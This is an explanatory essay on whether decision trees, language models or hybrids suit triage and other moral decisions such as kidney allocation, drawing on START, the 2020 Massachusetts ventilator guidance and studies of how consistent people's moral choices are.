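# Decision Trees, Language Models and Hybrids for Triage and Other Moral Decisions

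## What are the two kinds of system, and why is triage a moral decision?

Triage means deciding which patients to treat first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Ambulance crews triage at the site of a crash or a bombing, and the COVID-19 pandemic raised the question of who should get a ventilator if a hospital ran short. Triage requires both medical facts, such as how fast a patient is breathing, and a judgement about whose claim to treatment is stronger. Allocating donated kidneys also requires both.

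Two kinds of computer system could make such decisions or advise the people who make them. A decision tree asks a fixed sequence of questions about a case and ends in a decision. It is a transparent model, meaning that a person can read and follow its whole rule. Short lists of if-then rules and points scores are also transparent models. A large language model (from here on, a language model), such as the one ChatGPT runs on, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word piece. It can take in a case described in ordinary prose, including unusual details, whereas a tree takes in only the answers to its questions.

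### START as a tree

A widely used protocol for disasters, START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), is already a decision tree. Staff of Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 so that first responders could classify casualties quickly. Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, describe it as a simple flowchart that seems ideal for use by AI models. For an adult it runs like this:

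1. Can the casualty walk to a place the responder points out? If yes, the tag is green (minor). If no, go on.
2. Is the casualty breathing? If no, the responder opens the airway. If breathing does not start, the tag is black (dead or expected to die); if it starts, the tag is red (immediate). If the casualty was breathing all along, go on.
3. Is the breathing rate above 30 a minute? If yes, red. If no, go on.
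4. Is the pulse at the wrist absent, or does a fingernail take more than two seconds to regain its colour after a press? If yes, red. If no, go on.
5. Can the casualty follow a simple command? If no, red. If yes, the tag is yellow (delayed).

For example, a woman has a broken leg and a head injury after a bus crash. She cannot walk, so she is not green. She is breathing unaided, 24 times a minute, so the responder moves past the second and third questions. She has a pulse at the wrist, and her fingernail regains its colour in a second. The responder asks her to squeeze his hand. She does not, so her tag is red, but it would have been yellow if she had.

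Anyone who doubts the tag can check the five answers to find the one that decided it, and two responders who record the same answers must assign the same colour. The tree also has sharp cutoffs. At 30 breaths a minute the woman moves on to the fourth question, but at 31 she would have been tagged red at the third.

### Where the facts stop

Every question in START has a factual answer, but the facts alone don't settle what the rescuer should do. A rescuer with only one patient, who was not breathing, would keep trying to revive them. Under START, the rescuer opens the airway and, if that fails, attempts nothing more until everyone else has been treated. Giving up one person's small chance to protect the larger chances of others reflects a moral view about how to count lives. Doctors' organisations hold this view openly. In its *Statement on Medical Ethics during Public Health Emergencies*,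 the World Medical Association (WMA, 2023) accepts that triage in extreme conditions can mean "setting aside some people for non-treatment" where others are more likely to benefit. In its disaster statement, now archived, the WMA acknowledged that triage often leaves some of the most seriously injured with only symptom control, such as pain relief.

START also takes no account of how many casualties or ambulances there are, and it does not rank people within a colour. If two casualties are red and only one ambulance is free, choosing between them requires a further principle. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, set out four principles for life-and-death cases, such as two patients who need the same ventilator. They leave routine emergency-department triage aside. The first principle is to maximise benefit, by saving the most lives or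 the most years of life. The second is to treat people equally, which taken strictly means a lottery. The third is to give priority to the worst off, and the fourth is to reward people for what they do for others, such as volunteering or raising children.

To study these principles, Keßler and Krumpal tied each one to features of a patient, and they tied two of them to "chance of survival". Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with treatment and the other has a 20% chance. Maximising benefit means treating the first patient, "sickest first" means treating the second, and a lottery means choosing without regard to either chance. People who favour different principles can agree on every medical fact about both patients, so another test or scan won't resolve their disagreement.

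This makes it hard to measure how good a triage system is, because accuracy needs a right answer to compare against. The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to address this problem. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a method from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the edge of an organ. An algorithm counts as comparable to the experts if the line it draws falls within the spread of theirs. For triage, the programme planned to collect the decisions of trusted people and check where an algorithm's decisions fall among them. This replaces the right answer with a range of acceptable ones, but leaves open who counts as trusted.

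### The thief and the person who tried to stop the thief

A triage decision can change with the values applied, even when the medical facts stay the same. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, built software for comparing language models under different value instructions. They demonstrated it with a scenario in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and a medic must decide whom to treat. The thief's injuries are objectively more serious. With instructions to answer from established medical knowledge, a small open language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, chose the thief, citing the severity of the injuries. With instructions to put high emphasis on "rewarding moral deservingness", it chose the other person, citing greater "moral merit". This is one screenshot of one scenario, so it is not evidence of how reliably a model does this.

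The second instruction came from an earlier paper, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), which assembled 62 triage scenarios around six decision-maker attributes, or measurable tendencies in how someone decides: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Moral desert here means giving an advantage to patients with more moral merit, such as someone who was harmed while helping others. Fairness means valuing nobody more for their group, identity or prior actions. A medic cannot satisfy both definitions in the thief's case.

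If START tags the thief red and the other person yellow, the thief is treated first. Desert plays no part in this result, because none of START's five questions is about how the injury happened. If the two people swapped roles but kept their injuries, each would keep the same tag. A tree that includes only severity cannot represent the question on which the two instructions differ. START's designers could add a branch ("Was this person committing a crime?"), but they would then have to decide whether it comes before severity or only breaks ties, what counts as a crime, and how a paramedic should establish guilt at the roadside.

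Sometimes two patients are in equally serious condition, and ranking them by severity doesn't settle who gets priority. In another scenario that Hu and colleagues used, an ambulance has room for one patient, an armed robber is already in it, and the clerk he shot is lying in the shop in equally serious condition.

Leaving what patients deserve out of the tree is a moral position, though a respectable one. Under the 2006 text of the WMA's disaster statement, reprinted in the *Handbook of WMA Policies* (2006), physicians selecting patients who may be saved were to consider "only their medical status". The 2023 statement is a little looser, saying that triage should rest "principally" on factors relevant to health. *Ethical Dilemmas in Disaster Medicine* notes continuing disputes over whether age, social status or profession (being a health worker, for example) should affect priority.

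### How a tree gets its questions

Experts can write a decision tree, as they did with START, or an algorithm can learn one from past cases. The algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until it meets a stopping rule.

To see what "best separates" means, suppose that five of ten past patients turned out to be emergencies. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$ for two outcomes, where $p$ is the share of emergencies. For these ten patients it is 0.5, the maximum. Asking whether the breathing rate exceeds 30 splits them into a group of four, all emergencies (impurity 0), and a group of six with one emergency (impurity 0.28), for an average of 0.17 weighted by group size. Asking whether the patient is over 60 splits them into two groups of five, one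 with three emergencies and the other with two, for an average of 0.48. The algorithm chooses the breathing question because it gives the lower average impurity.

An algorithm that splits its data too many times starts to fit the noise. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees, but nobody can read hundreds of trees as one rule. A learned tree also depends on which outcome its training data records. If the data records who died, the tree predicts deaths, and people still have to decide what to do about the prediction. If it records whom doctors treated first, the tree reproduces the doctors' values along with their medical judgment, and its branches don't show which is which.

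### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model receives a text called a prompt. In the triage studies, the prompt contains general instructions, a description of the case, the question and a numbered list of options. The model computes a score for every word piece that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The decision is the option number that appears in the output.

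Picking at random in line with the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how far the less likely pieces get a chance. If $z_i$ is the score of piece $i$ and $T$ the temperature, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "thief" a probability of 0.6 and "defender" 0.4. At 0.7, the setting Hu and colleagues used when they sampled several answers per scenario, the probability of "thief" rises to about 0.64, so roughly one answer in three is still "defender". As the temperature approaches zero, the model always answers "thief". Ravichandran and colleagues used this last option, known as greedy decoding. The model's leaning is the same in all of these cases, but the temperature affects whether a user can tell how slight it is.

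Many systems also write out some reasoning before the answer. Each new word depends on the words already there, so reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) describes prompts for both orders. When the heading "Decision" came before the heading "Scratchpad", models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompts. Some newer models have a thinking mode that a user can switch on or off, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five of these models with it on and off.

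### Four things that "consistency" can mean

People who call a decision-maker inconsistent may mean any of four faults, and a system can have one without the others.

A system is repeatable if it makes the same decision every time it gets the same input. If it receives an identical description of the woman from the bus crash ten times and labels her red nine times and yellow once, it is not repeatable. Franc and colleagues define repeatability this way and distinguish it from reproducibility, their term for the variation between differently written prompts about the same patient.

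Their reproducibility comes close to invariance, which means getting the same decision when only morally irrelevant wording or order changes. Listing the defender before the thief, for example, should make no difference. Greedy decoding does not guarantee this. If the new order lowers the probability of "thief" from 0.55 to 0.45, the model goes from always answering "thief" to always answering "defender". Testing for invariance takes care, because rewording a question can introduce a morally relevant difference. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) holds a scenario fixed and varies how the question is framed, but some of its framings reflect slightly different moral tensions, so a changed answer to one of those may be legitimate.

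Judgements are transitive if, whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C. Transitive priorities therefore cannot form a circle. A rule can be easy to read and still violate transitivity. Suppose a hospital compares patients two at a time, treating the one with the better chance of survival if the chances differ by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise the younger one. Ana is 30 with a 50% chance, Ben is 50 with 58%, and Cleo is 70 with 66%. Ana goes before Ben and Ben before Cleo, both because of age, but Cleo goes before Ana because of survival. The rule gives the same three answers every time, yet it puts none of the patients first.

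The fourth sense of consistency is treating like cases alike. *Right vs. Right* (2024) defines moral consistency this way, as responding consistently to situations of similar moral significance. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* describes a parent who steals out of need, in three versions that make the parent desperately poor, working-class or a middle-class professional. Whether these cases are alike is debatable, since a professional may have had other ways to feed a child. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same set of answers is inconsistent.

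START gives the same result every time once someone has recorded the five answers. Wording can affect the person recording them, but not the result after that. START's weakness is that it may treat different cases alike, rather than like cases differently. It treats the thief and the defender the same whenever their vital signs match, and anyone who believes treatment should depend on what people deserve will say their cases differ.

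### A model that people can read, and a model that supplies an explanation

With START, the rule that makes the decision is also the explanation of it. The rule can still be a bad one, since a tree that put the rich first would be just as easy to read, but people can find the offending line and object to it. A language model instead gives its reasons in a passage of text. That passage may be a faithful explanation, which states what actually produced the decision, or merely a plausible one that people find convincing. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such explanations are often constructed after the fact. The link between explanation and decision can be loose, as in the fullest version of Hu and colleagues' system, where a weighted vote over ten sampled answers makes the decision and the explanation is the reasoning from one answer that the software picks at random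 from the winning side.

Readable rules also have a drawback. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, points out that people usually justify decisions to each other in a back-and-forth exchange, which a fixed rule does not allow. The study also says one could argue that neural networks or random forests would fit better if the only goal were to predict people's moral judgements accurately, but that they are less interpretable. This is the standard form of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

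That argument is speculative, and it combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Opaque models may or may not predict moral judgements better than a small tree does on the same cases. Language models may pick up morally relevant detail that a tree lacks and be just as stable, or they may be unstable and still miss the detail. Even if each kind of system has the weakness its critics expect, a hybrid in which a language model reads the case and an explicit rule determines the choice might avoid both weaknesses or combine them.

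## Should a moral decision be consistent or flexible, and how consistent are people?

An old argument for deciding by rule is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two patients with the same injuries reach a hospital a day apart, and one doctor sends the first to intensive care while another keeps the second on an ordinary ward. The second patient has grounds for complaint even if each doctor could defend their decision, because the difference came from which doctor was on duty.

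In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. Some judges are harsher than others overall, some rank the cases differently, and the same judge may decide differently on different days. At an insurance company they studied, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

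Where a true answer exists, noise adds to error just as bias does:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

If doctors' estimates of survival are 10 percentage points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. Removing the scatter would halve the error without changing the bias. A choice between two patients has no agreed true value to put into this formula, but researchers can still measure the scatter, because that requires only several judgements of the same case. The complaint about the rota also still applies.

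Norman Daniels and James Sabin argue in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002) that, because fair-minded people disagree about how to ration care, the rules should come from a fair process instead of an agreed principle. They call their account "accountability for reasonableness". Whoever sets the limits must publish the decisions and the reasons for them, and fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, and somebody must enforce these requirements. The appeal matters as much as the publicity, because it means new evidence or a hard case can change the rule for everyone who comes later.

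*A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* argues that nurses who answer emergency calls should apply the protocol uniformly, because decisions based on intuition and personal opinion tend to differ.

### What a rule misses

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. Because the generalisation and the purpose never match perfectly, a rule applies to some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. START's breathing question is meant to find people who will die without immediate help, but a man with a broken ankle who is panicking and breathing 34 times a minute gets a red tag. A woman who is bleeding internally, but whose pulse, breathing and alertness are still normal, gets a yellow tag if she cannot walk.

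Schauer thinks a rule is only a rule if people follow it even where it gives the wrong result, but that accepting those results can be worthwhile when the people applying the rule would often be wrong about which cases are exceptions.

Jonathan Dancy makes a deeper objection in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. His main premise is that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if the lender stole it from a library. In kidney allocation, having young children might count in a patient's favour, but hardly if the patient has been violent towards them.

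Some transparent models have more trouble than others when the same fact can count for one patient and against another. A simple points score that adds two points for dependent children adds them in every case. A decision tree can treat the fact differently on different branches, but someone has to foresee the reversal and build the branch for it.

### Can the exceptions go into the rule?

Defenders of rules answer that a known exception can become part of the rule, as in "return what you borrowed, unless the lender stole it." Or they say that the original rule misstated the reason, which is having borrowed something from its rightful owner, and that this reason always counts. Dancy disputes the second answer, arguing that the borrowing itself is the reason and the lender's rightful ownership is a background condition that allows it to count. He also doubts that anyone could list all such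 conditions.

A hospital can use an incomplete list of exceptions if it is good enough and short enough for a tired nurse to apply. Each exception adds a fact that somebody must establish, and a very broad one ("unless the doctor thinks otherwise") restores the discretion that the rule was meant to limit. Brad Hooker raised a further objection to particularism in 2000, that people would find it hard to predict or trust someone who recognised no principles. A particularist can reply that good judgement can be reliable without being codified, but its reliability would then need to be checked.

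Dancy agrees with his opponents that two cases alike in every respect must get the same verdict. A doctor who treats the violent parent differently is exercising judgement in Dancy's sense. But particularism doesn't justify choosing Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Thursday when the facts are the same and the doctor has given the case no further thought.

### Ventilators in Massachusetts

In spring 2020, several US states wrote rules for who would get a ventilator if COVID-19 caused a shortage. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), issued on 7 April, aimed to maximise the number of life-years saved. Priority depended on a patient's chances of surviving the present illness and the years after it. The department wanted a fair process under which "similarly situated people are treated similarly", and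 it asked for a balance between decision frameworks and clinical judgement. It listed factors that doctors must ignore, including race, disability, ability to pay and perceived social worth.

Advocates for disabled people, older people and communities of colour objected anyway. In a fact sheet, the Center for Public Representation (2020), which campaigned for changes, warned that patients could be treated unfairly because of pre-existing conditions, assumptions about disability or quality of life, or past difficulty in getting health care. A rule can rank Black patients lower without using race if it counts illnesses that are more common among people who have had worse care.

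The department revised the text on 20 April, thirteen days after publishing it. The revision required decisions to be based on the likelihood of short-term survival and removed from consideration conditions that might affect long-term survival, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Massachusetts revises guidelines for crisis care amid unconscious bias concerns*.

A simplified score with invented points shows the effect of such a change. Doctors give each patient one to four points for how badly the organs are failing, add two for a serious long-term illness, and treat the patient with fewer points first. Rosa has four points, two for her organs and two for kidney disease. Tom has three for his organs and no long-term illness, so he gets the ventilator under the first version. Once long-term illness no longer counts, Rosa has two points to Tom's three, so she gets it, even though neither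 patient's condition has changed.

Short-term survival is also hard to score fairly. Many states used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which assigns points for organ failure. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with equivalent scores. Patients with the same SOFA score therefore did not always have the same chance of survival, and a hospital ranking by that score would have placed some Black patients too low. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* followed 498 adults whom hospitals had scored in advance, in case rationing began. The proportion of Black patients in the lowest priority group was nearly twice that of other patients. This difference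 could reflect a faulty score or real differences in how ill the patients were, so Miller and colleagues' comparison at equal scores matters more here.

Tennessee tried adding an exception. In a June 2020 letter, the Center for Public Representation described a revised state policy that required "reasonable modifications" to SOFA, so that doctors would assess disabled patients on their actual risk of dying. This fixes the rule, but doctors must again use judgement, within narrower limits than before, to decide which points reflect the disability and which reflect the acute illness.

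Massachusetts reopened its guidance in August. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health added members to its working group, including the head of a disability policy organisation, and took public comments on a draft for six days in October. In the final text, the statement of purpose no longer mentions life-years and now includes the phrase "taking equity matters into account".

The episode supports Daniels and Sabin fairly well. Critics could point to the offending criterion because the state had published it, and one revision corrected it for every hospital. Doctors judging case by case might have given the same patients lower priority without leaving a written rule that anyone could object to. The episode also supports the critics of rules, because a committee of mostly doctors and ethicists had either not foreseen the problem or not thought it decisive.

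### How often people reverse their own choices

The case for leaving room for individual judgement, as particularists want, depends partly on how steady that judgement is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients switched between left and right and their features reordered. After excluding people who had answered fewer than half the questions, the researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

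One of the contested pairs in the second study looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Overall, 52.9% of the answers favoured A. Each participant's stability is the share of showings on which they made their more frequent choice. Average stability for this pair was 86.4%, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in seven. Across the four pairs that divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time according to the paper's tables, although the abstract gives 10–18%. On pairs with an obvious answer, stability was about 99%. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

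These percentages slightly overstate how consistent people are. The measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who decided by coin toss at each of twenty showings would score about 59% on average, because one side nearly always comes up more often by luck.

Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. On the pair above, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and people were less stable when their own weights put the two patients nearly level (the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43). Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they weren't contradicting themselves. But the choice still matters to the patients, and if two claims really are equal, an open lottery would be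 fairer than a choice that depends on the decision-maker's mood.

People may also change how they weigh features from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 74%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while those of a single person used one session each and so had less data. An artificial participant that followed a fixed rule without error reached only 88–89% agreement between sessions, so the gap between 80% and 88% is better evidence of real change.

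*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, found a similar amount of inconsistency among 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. About two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the checks dropped out before a third session, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious.

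*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) also used choices collected over two weeks, from groups of 30 and 80 people. The data apparently come from the same survey as Boerstler and colleagues', so the results aren't independent confirmation. Adding a measure of each participant's stability as an input to a model of the whole group barely changed its accuracy (by −0.7 to +0.2 percentage points).

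These participants were all lay people choosing between fictional kidney patients, with nothing at stake. The range is similar for other dilemmas, however. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

### Do training and a protocol fix it?

Triage nurses have both a consistent procedure and some flexibility. The Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, is a set of flowcharts. A nurse picks the chart that fits the patient's complaint, finds which listed sign or symptom (the "discriminator") applies, and reads off one of five levels of urgency.

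Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, sent written cases to Brazilian nurses who had passed a 12-hour course in the system. The 361 who took part matched the official level of urgency on an average of 21.7 cases out of 28, or 78%. Some of those matches would happen by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

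$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o$ at 0.78 and $p_e$ at about 0.28, kappa is 0.69, the value the study reported. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When 153 of the nurses did the same cases again, their kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.70, only slightly higher than the full group's agreement with the answer key. The flowcharts hadn't changed, so the variation must have come from how the nurses read the cases and used the charts. They had the most trouble choosing the discriminator, with only 16.4 correct out of 28.

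A Swedish study comes closer to separating the protocol from the discretion around it. Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, gave 30 written cases to 34 ambulance nurses. SATS, the South African Triage Scale, combines a score for vital signs with a list of warning signs, and the Swedish version lets a nurse move a patient up if the result looks too low. Nurses did this in 25 of the 30 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60 with these changes and 0.62 without them, which suggests that discretion was not the main source of disagreement. Values under 0.67 conventionally count as poor. In nine cases, the nurses' ratings included all four triage colours.

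The researchers had told the nurses that there were no predefined correct answers, which may have encouraged them to differ. Even so, much of the inconsistency in triage seems to arise before anyone uses discretion, when a person answers the protocol's questions about a patient. A decision tree's repeatability does not reduce this inconsistency.

Extensive experience probably makes people more consistent. In *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (2024), Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues had two instructors in the Manchester system rate 124 cases from one day at a German emergency department. The instructors agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.82. Four doctors with no training in the system averaged 0.68 against the agreed ratings. These are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, so they can't be compared directly with the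 Brazilian or Swedish figures.

Two nurses can also agree on a patient's triage level and both be wrong. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million visits to US emergency departments that used this index, another five-level system, and estimated that staff had put about a third of the patients at the wrong level.

### The ceiling on agreement with people

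Researchers often judge a decision system by how often it matches human choices. If people answer the same case differently at different times, a system can match them every time only by luck. Suppose a person sees the same case repeatedly and chooses Patient A 86% of the time and Patient B the rest, with each answer independent of the others. A system that always answers A will match this person 86% of the time, and no system that sees only the case can do better on average.

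Now take a system that copies the person more faithfully and chooses A 86% of the time at random. It matches when both choose A or both choose B:

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

The closer imitation scores ten points lower and gives some patients the kidney for no reason that the person it imitates could defend. "Human-like" can therefore mean having only a person's settled priorities or having their lapses as well, and a single agreement score doesn't show which a system has achieved.

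The ceiling depends on which cases are tested. It hardly limits scores on pairs where people are 99% stable, so a test made up mostly of easy pairs will produce high scores that are a poor guide to performance on hard ones. The ceiling is lower still when one system has to give the same answer for everyone. On the pair in the table above, a system that always gave the majority's answer would match only 52.9% of the responses, however well it modelled the people who gave them. The ceiling also differs between people. In Keswani and colleagues' study, models fitted to participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

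Asking each person the same question several times would let researchers estimate the ceiling and compare a system with the person's usual answer. It would also improve DARPA's plan to check whether an algorithm's decisions fall within the spread of trusted people's decisions. If each person answers only once, that spread combines lasting disagreements between people with momentary changes in each person's answers, which makes the acceptable range look wider than it is.

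Averaging repeated answers works only if the changes are noise. Keswani and colleagues point out that some changes may be moral learning, in which case the later answers deserve more weight. Their most stable participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone; the participants would have to explain why they changed.

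Learning is a poor explanation when someone switches back and forth between answers, and in these studies repeated pairs differed only in when they appeared and how they were laid out. Layout is also all that changes when a language model's choice depends on which patient the prompt lists first. It is fair to judge how serious that fault is by comparing the model with people, but a patient who loses the kidney because of it has no reason to accept it just because people are inconsistent too.

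## How closely can a transparent model match human moral judgement?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the most accurate predictive models need not be too complicated for people to read, although many people who build them assume otherwise.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced the following model:

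1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms to COMPAS. It is short because CORELS charges for length. It looks for the list that minimises

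$$\text{share of cases wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

The comparison is limited evidence against opaque machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides better evidence. Its organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards, but readable models predicted defaults just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

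She theorizes that this happens so often because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. She has not met a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, but she allows that one could exist. Moral cases in ordinary prose are a harder test, because someone must first decide which facts become columns. In the case of the armed robber and the clerk he shot, a table might include injuries and blame but omit that the robber is already in the ambulance. Rudin's electrical grid data also included free-text repair tickets, and her team turned messy records into useful features over several rounds of work. But the team could check whether a new feature helped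 by looking at whether the grid failed, and moral dilemmas have no comparable record of right answers.

### Predicting who gets the kidney

Choices between kidney patients are a useful middle case because the judgement is moral but the facts already come in a table. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reused the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, taking 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second. After excluding repeated pairs and sessions with a failed attention check, the researchers had an average of about 383 answers per person from the first study and 330 from the second. They fitted a separate model to each person.

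Their model works in two steps. It first converts each fact about a patient into a score, using what the paper calls an editing rule. It then adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals:

$$P(\text{A gets the kidney}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature $i$ for the two patients, $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference into a probability. An editing rule can ignore a feature, count it only above some threshold, or give less and less credit for each additional unit. Its output must only rise or only fall as the feature increases, and it can also depend on one other fact about the same patient.

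For example, suppose a participant gives two points for having any dependents and takes off two for heavy drinking. Extra decades of life earn up to one point, but only for patients without dependents. With these invented scores, two patients might compare as follows:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 (2 points) | 0 (0 points) |
| Alcoholic drinks a day | 4 (−2 points) | 0 (0 points) |
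| Decades of life gained | 1 (0 points) | 3 (1 point) |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

The difference is −1, so the model gives a 27% chance that this participant would choose A. If B also had a dependent, B would gain two points but lose its one point for life gained. B would then lead by two points, and the chance that the participant would choose A would fall to 12%.

Each patient gets a single total, so these priorities are always transitive. They also stay the same if the patients swap left and right positions. People sometimes violate both conditions, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their model may idealise how someone decides.

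The researchers trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times with different splits. The average accuracies included these:

| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The logistic model is simpler than the two-step one. It multiplies the difference between the patients on each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, like a points score. It did about as well as anything else in the table, so replacing it with a less readable model would not have improved accuracy on these choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* had suggested that neural networks or random forests might fit better if accuracy were the only goal, but these results don't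 support that.

These results don't rule out an advantage for neural networks on other data, though. Each model had only about 230 to 270 answers to learn from, and the neural network had just two layers of ten units. A larger network trained on thousands of answers might outperform the transparent models. The small gaps at the top of the table also mean little, because the reported standard deviations are five or six percentage points.

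The decision tree's gap is bigger, at 7 points in the first study and 11 in the second. Part of it may arise because the researchers gave the logistic model the differences between the two patients but apparently gave the tree each patient's features separately. Such a tree cannot directly test whether A would gain more life than B. With gains of one, two or three decades, it needs four yes-or-no splits to work this out, and it must learn all of them from the data. A tree that could split on differences would probably do better.

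People's inconsistency limits how high any of these scores could go. The researchers removed the repeated pairs, so this test can't show how close 90% is to that limit.

### What the learned rules look like

One participant in the first study cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about past crimes. The two-step model learned that a first dependent mattered much more to this person than a second, and that extra decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this participant's choices, compared with 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the tree.

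The three models describe the same person's judgements differently. The logistic model showed which features mattered most and that crimes barely counted, but its fixed weights could not represent the jump at the first dependent. The tree's predictions were the worst of the three, but it captured this jump and showed that life gained mattered only when there were no dependents. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified the reasons someone used.

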